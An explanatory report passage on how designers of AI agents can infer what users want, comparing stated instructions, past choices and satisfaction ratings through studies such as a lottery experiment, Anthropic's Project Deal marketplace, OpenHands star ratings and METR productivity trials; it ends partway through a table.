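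Suppose a traveller says in an interview that they would pay $200 more for a nonstop flight, then books a flight with one stop to save $120. Perhaps they wanted to avoid a long wait or a rushed connection but found that hard to put into words, and "nonstop" was the closest simple description. The flight they booked had a 90-minute stop, so it would still fit what they wanted.

Or the traveller may have overstated the amount because they didn't have to pay it. Economists call this error *hypothetical bias*. Nonstop flights also generally burn less fuel, and the traveller may not have wanted to seem stingy to an interviewer who had just asked about climate change.

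The last possibility is that the traveller has two real wants that conflict. On reflection, they think a nonstop flight is worth the extra money, and they will think so again while waiting for their connection. But when they book, they want to save $120, because they can see the saving on the screen and the wait is still weeks away.

In the first three cases, the booking is probably the better guide to the traveller's next trip. In the fourth, an agent that learned from the booking would repeat a choice the traveller regrets.

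### How far actions fall short of words

Psychologists study one form of this problem as the *intention-behaviour gap*. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experimental tests in which researchers strengthened people's intentions to do something. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36.

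People can sincerely intend to do something and still not do it because they forget, run out of time or find it harder than they expected. An agent could remove some of those obstacles. For example, if a traveller always means to check in early but forgets, an agent that followed their stated intention would give them what they wanted, while one that copied their behaviour would check them in late.

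*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) pooled 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35. At that ratio, someone who says they would pay $200 for a nonstop flight would actually pay about $148. But the ratio was much higher in some studies, so a designer can't simply divide everyone's answer by 1.35.

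People can give unrealistic prices for an AI agent's help when they don't have to pay them. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults what they would pay for an AI system to do various tasks for them. The median price for a one-time service was $10, and 29% of the answers were zero. The highest answer, $200,000, alone adds $82 to the average of the 2,429 usable answers.

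### Thirteen choices against one instruction

Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment directly compares stated and enacted preferences as specifications for an AI agent. Between February and April 2026, 296 US adults completed it online. Ellis and Huang excluded six whose instructions contained nothing useful and 23 who had pasted text into theirs, leaving 267.

Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote an instruction for an AI agent, and then made 13 new choices. They had a financial reason to take the instruction seriously because, on top of a $5 fee, they received the winnings from one lottery, which an agent using their instruction might have chosen. The agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

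| What the agent had to go on | Match rate | Gain over no information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% | – |
| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% | 3 points |
| The person's written instruction | 71% | 6 points |
| An instruction that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% | 8 points |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% | 9 points |

An agent given no information about a person matched 65% of their choices, because many people choose alike. For instance, almost everyone picks a lottery that is better in every respect. Giving the agent the instruction raised the match rate by six points, to 71%, while giving it the choices raised the rate by nine, to 74%. The gain from the choices was 50% larger, and the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

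The benefit is small in absolute terms. Out of 13 new choices, the agent got about 8.5 right with no information, 9.2 with the instruction and 9.6 with the earlier choices. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because people don't always repeat their own choices. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to each person's 13 choices, was right 75% of the time, no better than the agent.

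Designers may care more that the agent needed only two choices to match the written instruction, provided they came from the harder pairs. Two easy choices were not enough, since they reveal little about how one person differs from another.

### Why the instructions fell short

Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. Their best evidence comes from instructions that Claude wrote after seeing the same choices and directions as each person. These predicted the person's new choices significantly better than the person's own instruction did, and about as well as the person's earlier choices did. So the necessary information can be written down, but people didn't manage to do it. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. Claude used words such as "expected" and "value" far more often, while people more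 often wrote "highest" and "chance".

Ellis and Huang's second set of tests makes it less likely that Claude is simply good at following instructions written by Claude. When they gave Claude's instructions to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, it matched 74% of people's choices. With instructions it wrote itself, GPT-5.4 matched 71%, the same as Claude did with people's own instructions. The quality of the writing therefore seems to matter more than whether the same model writes and reads it.

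Ellis and Huang also report that the two agents' match rates were closer when a person's instruction resembled Claude's in meaning. This evidence is much weaker, because the relationship was marginally significant and resemblance explained about 1% of the variation in the gap between the rates.

Some preferences are harder to describe than others. Six of the 13 pairs in each set tested for patterns related to the Allais paradox, in which people's choices break a basic rule of economic theory. Suppose someone prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. According to the theory, the person should still choose the $30 option, but many people switch. Someone who switches might write "I prefer certainty", which accurately describes the first choice but gives an agent little help with the second.

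People who showed more of these patterns were harder to predict. Each additional pattern, up to four, lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the agent with the instruction and by 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed none. Choices were therefore most useful for people whose preferences didn't follow a simple rule, which fits the idea that some wants are hard to express.

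### When the two agents disagreed

The two agents made different predictions for about a quarter of the new choices. Each pair had only two lotteries, so one of the agents had to be right. The overall match rates imply that the agent with the choices was right in roughly 56% of these cases. Yet when Ellis and Huang gave Claude both the instruction and the choices, it followed the instruction in 67% of them. GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of the cases where its own two agents disagreed. When a designer gives an agent both kinds of information, the model they pick therefore also determines how much weight each kind gets.

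People weren't much help in deciding whether an agent should act on their written instruction or on their past choices. They chose between the two after writing the instruction. Of the people for whom one agent did better than the other, 56% had picked the better one, not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.133).

That finding is less damning than it sounds. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with any figure from 49% to 63%. The two agents also disagreed on only about three of each person's 13 choices, so even if neither agent was better for someone, one would often have come out ahead two to one by chance, and nobody could have predicted which.

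People's beliefs are clearer evidence of misjudgement. People who chose the agent with the instruction expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who chose the agent with the past choices were right on average about which was better, but greatly overestimated the difference.

### From lotteries to flights

Ellis and Huang tested only lotteries, which consist of prizes and probabilities. Flights have many more features, and an instruction can cover situations that past choices never included. For example, a traveller can write "I'm allergic to dogs", but an agent couldn't learn this from 13 bookings without a dog on board. Written instructions may therefore do better relative to choices in everyday tasks than they did with lotteries.

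In the experiment, people wrote their instructions with their 13 choices still on the screen. Most people who instruct an agent have no such list in front of them and may do worse. Participants also didn't think aloud, so the experiment doesn't show whether a think-aloud transcript would have added anything to the choices.

The test also favoured learning from people's choices, because Ellis and Huang judged both agents by whether they predicted what people chose next, not by how satisfied people were with the result. If someone tends to pick the lottery with the biggest prize and later regrets it, an agent that copies the habit scores better than one that follows the person's instruction to play it safe.

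### Same goal, different instructions

People who want the same thing can also get different results from their agents. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for AI agents that negotiated the price of a used 2020 Toyota Camry. If the talks failed, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. A deal between those prices gave the two sides $4,000 to split, and participants earned a bigger bonus when their agents got more of it.

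Everyone wrote instructions for both a buyer and a seller, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting. Because the experiment gave everyone the same goal, differences in taste or attitude to risk shouldn't have affected the results. Yet according to *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the results varied widely, at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. The wording of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation, and the writers' personal characteristics for about 17%.

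Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own goals "machine fluency", but some of what they measured may be bargaining skill. A person who doesn't know that a low opening offer can help won't tell the agent to make one, however well they write. The traveller's sentence about cheap flights required no such tactics, so the differences might be smaller for a simple purchase.

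Even so, the experiment is a reason not to treat an agent's results as evidence of what its user wanted. If one agent pays $21,000 for the car and another pays $19,000, the first buyer may have cared at least as much about the price as the second.

### What professionals say about their use of AI

People's descriptions of how they already use AI can also differ from records of that use. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an AI that interviewed 1,250 professionals for about 10 to 15 minutes each. 65% described AI's main role in their work as *augmentation*, in which a person and the AI work on a task together, and 35% described it as *automation*, in which the AI does the task itself. But when Anthropic classified people's actual conversations with Claude, the split was 47% augmentation and 49% automation.

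Anthropic gives several possible explanations for the gap between the interviews and the records. People may exaggerate their own part in the work, either by reporting something different from what they do or by seeing their work with AI as more collaborative than it looks in the records. The professionals interviewed may also have differed from the users in the records, or used other companies' AI for other tasks. And users may revise the result after the chat ends, which would make the conversation look more automated than the work was.

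The two figures also measure different things, since the interview figure is a share of people and the usage figure is a share of conversations. Suppose the 65% who called their use mainly augmentation use AI that way in 60% of their conversations, and the other 35% do in 25% of theirs. If everyone has the same number of conversations, augmentation makes up about 48% of the total (0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 25%). Almost exactly the gap that Anthropic found could therefore appear even if everyone described their own use truthfully.

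Usage also shifted toward augmentation, which rose from 47% in August 2025 to 52% in November, just before Anthropic published the interviews, while automation fell to 45% (Anthropic, 2026, January Economic Index). This narrows the gap between the interviews and usage from 18 points to 13. Augmentation had risen slightly again by February (Anthropic, 2026, March report).

The wish to look good may still have influenced participants' answers. In the interviews, 69% of the general workforce sample mentioned social stigma around using AI at work, and one fact-checker said, "I don't tell anyone my process". Participants had also agreed to let Anthropic publish their transcripts. Someone who hides their use of AI from colleagues might well describe it to an interviewer as teamwork. To test this, researchers would need interviews and usage records from the same people.

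### How much autonomy people say they want

Wheeler and colleagues asked their 289 respondents about nine tasks each, drawn from 45 that ranged from booking travel to coping with emotional distress. Respondents imagined an AI system that could do the whole task and said how much of it they would want the system to do. They chose "the entire amount" 15% of the time and "none" 16% of the time, and otherwise chose "a little", "a moderate amount" or "a lot". They were most willing to hand over travel, where 21% of answers were "the entire amount" and 10% were "none". For mental health and emotional support, 32% of answers were "none".

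Some respondents wanted the agent to do the work but leave the final decision to them. One wanted an agent to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues see this as a broader preference for limited autonomy. But when people described in their own words how the AI should do a task, only 8.8% of the answers included an explicit request for review, approval or some other final say. The question didn't mention approval, so people who left it out may have taken it for granted or may not have cared.

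These answers also combine what people want with what they believe about the agent. Each extra point of trust in the AI went with wanting about half a point more automation, both on five-point scales. Someone who answers "none" may simply mean that they don't expect the agent to do the job well. If agents improve, that person could change their answer without changing what they want from a trip.

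Small changes in the question can also affect the answers. In a survey by the marketing agency Croud, 69% of Americans were open to having AI buy things on their behalf, according to MediaPost's *Study* (2026). In another survey, covered in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent more* (Hale, 2026), one in ten consumers trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval. *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* (Sandle, 2026) describes European research that found most people weren't ready to give an agent control of their money. The surveys had different samples, so their results aren't strictly comparable. But a person could easily be "open to" an agent's purchases and still want to approve each one. A designer who had read only the first survey might leave out the approval step.

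### How much autonomy people grant

Records of real use suggest different preferences, though mostly among programmers. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. In manual mode, it asks the user's permission before many actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests and turn them off from the start in 25% of interactive sessions.

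If people's choices show what they want, Claude Code users seem to want far more autonomy for their agent than the survey respondents did. But programmers who chose to use a coding agent are an unusual group, and undoing a change to code is often easier than undoing a purchase. The survey respondents also described an ideal arrangement for one task at a time, while Claude Code users may face dozens of requests in the middle of a project.

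The 97% figure is hard to interpret. Users may be happy to leave decisions to the agent, or they may have checked each command and found it harmless. Anthropic thinks most of the commands were probably safe and routine, but also that many users click "approve" by reflex. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so the same people may want little say over single commands but a lot of say over the direction of the work. A designer who looked only at the command approvals would conclude that users don't want to be consulted.

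Other evidence suggests that approvals are a poor guide to what people want. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) were more likely to approve a request and move on when it was familiar or when they were short of time. Yet 57.9% of the study's survey respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who set rules for an agent in advance mostly told it to ask before acting. Most of the overreaching actions that went ahead did so because these same people approved them.

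People who tell an agent "Ask me first" express a wish to stay in control, but when they approve its requests, they seem to give that control away. If they clicked without reading, an agent that learned from their approvals would mistake inattention for consent and stop asking.

Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approving each step more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to have changed how they supervise the agent rather than stopped supervising it, which a count of approvals alone would not show.

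### When choices are a poor guide

One reason to trust choices is that people bear the consequences. Someone who pays for a nonstop flight gives up money they could have spent on something else, which praising nonstop flights doesn't require. Choices can also reflect wants that people can't describe, as the lottery experiment suggests.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2024) argues against relying on users' choices. Many people spend hours on online platforms and later regret it. This may happen because platforms care more about profit than about their users, but the paper shows that it can also happen when a platform wants only to make its users happy and learns what they want by watching what they do.

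In one mathematical model, each user has an impulsive side that responds to whatever is appealing right now and a deliberate side that cares about lasting value. A user may keep scrolling because the next item is tempting, even though the deliberate side would rather stop. The platform sees only a long session and takes it as a sign of enjoyment. If it then makes its content more tempting, sessions can keep getting longer while users get less out of them, until some users quit. Making the content more valuable can also lengthen sessions, so session length alone doesn't show whether users are better off.

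The model is a theoretical argument about media platforms and doesn't measure how often people's wants conflict. But the same reasoning applies to an agent that learns from purchases. Suppose a traveller says, "No overnight flights, I always regret them", but has booked one on eight of their last ten trips, saving $90 each time. If the traveller would afterwards have paid $150 to have slept in a bed, each of those flights left them $60 worse off by their own reckoning.

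An agent that learns from these bookings will choose overnight flights every time. If the traveller's habits stay the same, it will match 80% of the choices they would have made, and cost them $600 over ten trips compared with daytime flights. An agent that follows the instruction will save them that money but match only 20% of those choices, so a designer who compares the two by match rate will pick the one that serves the traveller worse.

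This conclusion depends on the traveller really valuing a night's sleep at $150. If they were exaggerating and it is worth only $50 to them, each overnight flight leaves them $40 better off and the bookings are the better guide. The bookings and the instruction are the same in both cases, so neither is enough to determine which agent to use.

Behaviour also depends on the tool people are using. In its June Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared how people produce blog posts and articles with different products. Users typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times in its chat and Cowork products but wrote a single prompt in Claude Code, even though their requests were similar. People who want to delegate more may choose Claude Code, but the product probably also shapes how they work. An agent learning how closely people want to be involved in writing a blog post would therefore draw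 opposite conclusions from the chat and Claude Code sessions.

People also don't always endorse what they do. All 125 creative professionals Anthropic interviewed wanted to stay in control of their work, but many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. "I hate to admit it, but the plugin has most of the control," said one musician. A tool trained only on this musician's behaviour would not learn to give any of that control back.

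Behaviour therefore shows what people really want only if they know their options, pay attention when they choose, and still agree with the choice when they think about it later. Ellis and Huang's participants largely met the first two conditions, because they saw every prize and probability and had money at stake. Someone approving an agent's fiftieth command of the afternoon may not know their options or be paying attention.

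What people want after reflection is not necessarily what they really want. The students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster ended up less satisfied than those who didn't. People may also describe the person they would like to be. A traveller who says they want a 6 a.m. flight to "make the most of the day" may be miserable on it, and their habit of leaving at ten may be a better guide to what suits them.

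### Finding out which preference to follow

Designers can often work out why a traveller's words and bookings disagree by changing the conditions under which the traveller answers.

| Possible cause | What the designer could try | If this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The want is hard to put into words | Have a model write a rule from past bookings and show it to the traveller | The traveller recognises the rule as what they meant |
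| The answer cost nothing | Repeat the question with a real booking at stake | The amount drops |
| The traveller wanted to look good | Let them answer in private, without an interviewer | The answer moves closer to their bookings |
| Considered and momentary wants conflict | Offer a binding rule well before the next trip | The traveller accepts it, even though it costs money |

The last test separates the two explanations for the overnight flights. The designer could offer to block such flights for the next three trips and tell the traveller that this will cost about $90 each time. A traveller who expects to be tempted again and wants to avoid it has good reason to accept, while one who was exaggerating has little. Real money is still at stake, but the traveller decides before seeing any particular $90 saving on the screen.

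Some travellers will accept the rule and later ask the agent to break it. A request made at the checkout could come from the impulse they wanted protection from, or from a new reason, such as a funeral the next morning. The designer should set in advance how the traveller can cancel the rule, for example by confirming the request an hour later or by giving a reason that the agent records. Otherwise, the agent would have to decide which of the traveller's wants should count.

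## How far user satisfaction can serve as the test

When what a traveller says they want differs from what they book, a designer could have the agent follow each for a few trips and ask which trips the traveller was happier with. People use an agent to get things they will be glad to have, so this seems like the natural final test of a specification. But a high rating may also reflect the agent's skill, good luck, or relief at not having to do the job.

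### Satisfied with what?

A single satisfaction rating combines a user's reactions to different parts of an agent's work. Suppose the agent books a good flight, but interrupts the traveller twelve times and picks a window seat for someone who always sits on the aisle. The traveller may be pleased with the flight, annoyed by the interruptions and doubtful that the agent understands what they want.

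*Satisfaction with the result* concerns what the agent delivered. Researchers ask people to rate a purchase or rank several results, or they watch whether people keep what the agent bought. *Satisfaction with the process* concerns the experience of using the agent, and researchers often measure it with a rating after each task. *Satisfaction with being represented* concerns whether the agent acted on the person's own preferences, and researchers usually measure it by asking how strongly people agree that it did.

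Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, distinguishes acting for a person, which succeeds if they feel well served, from standing in for them, which succeeds if the agent does what they would have done. These goals can conflict even when everything goes well. An agent that finds a better flight than the traveller would have chosen does well at acting for them but badly at standing in for them.

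### Project Deal

Project Deal, a marketplace for Anthropic staff, measured people's satisfaction after agents had traded their real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes, and their answers shaped their agents' instructions. Each person had a $100 budget. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and the employees could not approve deals or step in. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to swap the goods.

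Anthropic also ran three copies of the market, and no goods changed hands in these copies. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants didn't know about this difference. Each person's interview stayed the same across all four markets, so the experiment varied the agent while keeping the specification fixed.

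| Measure | Result with the stronger agent | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |
| Fairness of a deal, from 1 to 7 | 4.05, compared with 4.06 | Not given |

The median item cost $12, so a couple of dollars was a noticeable share of the price. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

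The scale makes it hard to tell from the fairness ratings whether people missed the difference. A 1 meant that the deal was unfair to one party and a 7 that it was unfair to the other, with 4 in the middle. An average near 4 could mean that people thought every deal was fair, or that their ratings of bargains and bad deals cancelled out.

The rankings are easier to interpret. After the trading, Anthropic showed people their results from all four markets and asked them to rank them. In the two mixed markets, 28 people had a stronger agent in one and a weaker agent in the other. Of these, 17 preferred the stronger agent's results and 11 preferred the weaker agent's. If each person were equally likely to prefer either, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 34% of the time (sign test, p = 0.345).

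The split therefore doesn't rule out a lack of preference, or establish one. The result would have been significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had agreed. Even if 70% of all people preferred what the stronger agent got them, a test of this size would detect that preference only about half the time. The satisfaction ratings are also imprecise. By a rough calculation, satisfaction with the stronger agent could have been anywhere from 0.3 points lower to 0.7 points higher.

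Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. A safer conclusion is that prices revealed a difference between the agents that the same group's ratings could not. Some of the 11 may also have had good reasons for their ranking, since they got different things in the two markets and a person might prefer a bike at a poor price to a bargain on a lamp.

The participants were 69 volunteers from an AI company, of whom 61 reached the rankings and only 52 finished the survey. Of those asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service, but saying so did not commit them to paying.

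User satisfaction can catch omissions that a test of predicted choices would miss. One agent bought its user exactly the same snowboard he already owned. Claude had modelled his taste so accurately that Anthropic found it uncanny, but the interviews didn't always draw out much detail, and his presumably didn't establish that he had no use for a second snowboard. A match rate based on which snowboard he liked best would have counted the purchase as a success, whereas asking whether he was glad to have it would probably have exposed the problem.

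Telling an agent how to negotiate had no detectable effect on its results. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference was no longer significant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less, either. The agents weren't simply ignoring instructions, since one spent the week bargaining as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its user's request. Anthropic notes that the result is in some tension with the car negotiations run by Imas and colleagues, where wording mattered. That may be partly because people in those negotiations wrote the instructions themselves and could practise.

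Price is also the wrong measure for some of these instructions. One participant wanted colleagues to think of them as "nice and not a haggler". An agent that haggled an extra $3 out of a colleague would have served this participant worse, despite getting a better price.

### Agents that people helped to design

Fell studied people's satisfaction with being represented by an agent. Twelve people in the UK each helped design an agent that would answer questions about home energy as they would. They first completed a survey about their values, personality, home and household, and OpenAI's GPT-5 turned the answers into a description of each person. In an online interview, they corrected the description, responded to three invented scenarios and saw how their agent responded to the same ones. If the answers differed too much, the agent's description was updated with what the person had said, and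 the agent tried again.

Afterwards, the people and their agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios. Without seeing the agents' new answers, 10 of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed.

The new answers gave less reason for confidence. Some agents always took the same side as their user, while others almost never did. People sometimes chose neither side, but the agents always picked one and were more likely to give strong opinions. One scenario proposed slowing electric-car charging when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the user opposed it. The interviews hadn't covered car charging. People worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents wrote about managing the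 grid.

The agents did best on questions where most people agreed. On those questions, an agent that knew nothing about its user might have done just as well.

Fell calls the proposed explanation an "overtrust engine", meaning that the design process produces the trust. During the interview, people saw answers that already matched their own or that improved after a correction, so most finished with a run of successes. They couldn't see how the agent would do on topics they hadn't tested. They may also have shown the *Barnum effect*, the tendency to accept general statements as personally accurate, which could be stronger when people see their own details in the description. They probably wanted the agent to work because they had helped build it.

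People also moved towards their agents' positions. One participant supported a rule that would discourage poorer households from watching television all day on discounted electricity. The agent instead stressed how hard it could be for such households to change when they used power. The participant then said it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". The agent may have helped the participant reach a more considered view, or offered an answer that made them look kinder. Either way, their approval was poor evidence that the original specification had been right.

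Fell cautions that 12 people are too few to estimate how common any of this is, and reports no statistical tests. Home energy is also an unfamiliar topic, and many people have no settled view on it. Someone might answer the same question differently a week later, so the new answers are not a fixed standard for judging the agents. Fell argues that the agents shared tendencies, such as favouring the same proposals, that no user could have spotted by looking at a single agent.

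The study also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that taking part caused the trust. Researchers could test this by giving some people an agent they had helped to design and others a finished agent with an equally accurate description. If the people who had helped with the design trusted their agents more, but those agents predicted their answers no better, Fell's explanation would look much stronger.

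### Star ratings for a software agent

The largest of these studies, *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025), collected satisfaction ratings from people using OpenHands, an open-source agent that writes and edits code. Each time the agent stopped working, users saw a prompt in the chat window to rate its performance from one to five stars. If a user gave several ratings in a session, the researchers averaged them.

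The dataset contains more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users, but only about 5% of sessions received a rating. The 1,747 rated sessions averaged 4.07 stars, but the average across all sessions could easily be different. If users had given the unrated sessions 3.5 stars on average, the overall average would be about 3.5.

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned conversations to different versions of the agent. Replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4 raised satisfaction by 5.86%, and replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5 lowered it by 7.83%. Ratings average about four stars, so these changes are roughly a quarter and a third of a star, respectively. Showing users the agent's plan raised satisfaction by 3.1%. All three models are now more than a year old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

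Anyone testing a specification has to account for the size of the model effects. A designer might interview users in March, give the agent the resulting profiles in April, and see ratings rise by 6%. If the company also switched models in April, the interviews may have contributed nothing. Project Deal and this study both varied the agent. To test a specification, a designer has to give the same agent two different specifications and assign trips or tasks to them at random.

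With so few ratings, Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict the missing ones from 15 features of each session, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had pushed code to a repository. They combined predictions and real ratings as follows:

estimated satisfaction = average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

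The weight λ depends on how closely the predictions follow the real ratings. Suppose the rated sessions average 4.1 stars, the model predicts an average of 4.0 for those sessions and 3.8 for the unrated ones, and λ is 0.5. The estimate is then 4.1 + 0.5 × (3.8 − 4.0), or 4.0. If the model always predicts half a star too low, the error cancels out because it lowers both predicted averages equally.

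This method narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40%. For the first change of model, the ratings alone were consistent with anything from a 4% drop to a 12% rise, while the combined method gave a rise of 2% to 8%. But the method assumes that rated and unrated sessions differ only in whether they have a rating. They looked similar on most features, although people who gave ratings sent more messages. If users who gave no rating were less happy in a way those features didn't capture, the method couldn't correct for it.

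The best model predicted users' ratings of single sessions poorly. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.29, accounting for about 8% of the variation. Language models that read the whole session did worse, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.23, and gave lower ratings than the users did. Some of the error may come from the ratings themselves, because people don't use stars consistently and Chen and colleagues didn't model that inconsistency.

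Satisfaction was also only weakly correlated (0.117) with pushing code, a sign that the work was useful. Satisfaction ratings often differed from benchmark results, which measure whether an agent can complete set tasks. GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven matching kinds of task. Users may have been reacting to something the benchmarks leave out, such as how well the agent understood them. Users of GPT-5 also sent 32% fewer messages and their sessions had 16% fewer code pushes, so in this case behaviour was consistent with the ratings.

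### Guessing satisfaction without asking

Since most people don't leave ratings, companies want to infer satisfaction from what users do. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, tried this with AI overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. They used 6,589 rated searches from a commercial search engine and 554 from a laboratory study with 31 people. A language model analyzed each action, such as clicking on a page or rewording the search, and then estimated the user's rating.

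The estimates correlated with real ratings at 0.46 for the search engine and 0.41 in the laboratory. In a version without special training, removing the information about behaviour lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.35 for the search engine and from 0.41 to 0.29 in the laboratory. Information about behaviour improves the estimates, but most of the variation in ratings remains unexplained.

The same action can come from a satisfied user or a dissatisfied one. Someone who spends more than 30 seconds on a page below the overview may be looking for an answer the overview didn't give, or the overview may have made them curious about a related topic. A traveller who opens an agent's booking five times could be worried about the connection or looking forward to the trip. Users also give fewer clues with an agent than on a search page, because a user who trusts the agent completely and one who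 has given up on it may both do nothing.

Ratings from simulated users are no substitute for ratings from real people either. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations that 146 people had with AI assistants and 1,856 in which a language model played the user. The tasks included planning trips and choosing gifts. On a scale from 0 to 2, the simulated users rated the assistants' answers 1.997 on average for practical usefulness, while people rated them 1.573. The simulated users gave positive feedback during nearly every conversation, while people gave no feedback in 72% of theirs. The assistants weren't identical in the two sets of conversations, but that is unlikely to explain the simulated users' near-perfect scores.

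A larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), reached a similar conclusion about agents. It tested 31 simulators against 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, which made the agents look more successful than they were with real users, and they gave uniformly more positive feedback than people did. But the language models that judged Chen and colleagues' software sessions were too harsh. A designer needs ratings from real people to find the direction of such errors and correct for them.

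### Memorable moments and forgotten hours

Even a sincere rating of a whole session depends on how people remember it. According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993) describes an early experiment in which people watched short films, with subjects ranging from penguins playing to an amputation. Each film had a short version and one three times as long. People rated their feelings continuously while watching and then rated the whole film. A weighted average of their peak and final ratings predicted the overall rating well, and including the film's length did not improve the prediction.

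Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) pooled 174 results in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak and end of an experience and people's overall judgement of it. The average of all the moments predicted that judgement about as well, so a rating usually reflects what the experience was like. It is likely to mislead when the peak or ending differs sharply from the rest, as when an agent asks clumsy questions for half an hour and then finds a bargain. The peak-end effect may also be weaker for small pleasures, since some experiments with small gifts did not find it.

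The finding about length is more troubling for agents, because people often use them to save time. Alaybek and colleagues found that how long an experience lasted had essentially no effect on how people judged it. A traveller might therefore give the same rating to an agent that needed ten minutes of mildly annoying supervision and one that needed an hour. Asking for a star rating after each stretch of work, as Chen and colleagues did, relies less on memory, but a plain average of those ratings still gives a one-minute stretch the same weight as a 40-minute one.

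People can also misjudge time when asked about it directly. In a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24% and, after the study, believed it had shortened them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

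The developers probably knew how long they had worked, since the measured times came mainly from their own records for each task. They misjudged how long the same work would have taken under the other condition, which they never experienced. A traveller who says an agent saved them an hour is making the same kind of comparison.

Those results describe AI tools from early 2025. A follow-up by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, found signs that AI now saves time. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and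 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

One of these developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The developer's satisfaction with the process is real, and it could be justified even if AI saved no time, because the work may be less tiring, but it doesn't measure how much time AI saved.

Self-reported gains have since grown. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers said AI made them three times as fast (the median answer) but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because knowing about the earlier trial made them more cautious, though they also do different work.

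A newer design avoids asking people to imagine working without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Researchers could add a satisfaction rating to an experiment like this to see whether it tracks the difference in speed.

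### What to measure alongside satisfaction

The right second measure depends on what the designer wants the rating to show.

| What a high rating is supposed to show | Second measure | Example with the traveller's agent |
|---|---|---|
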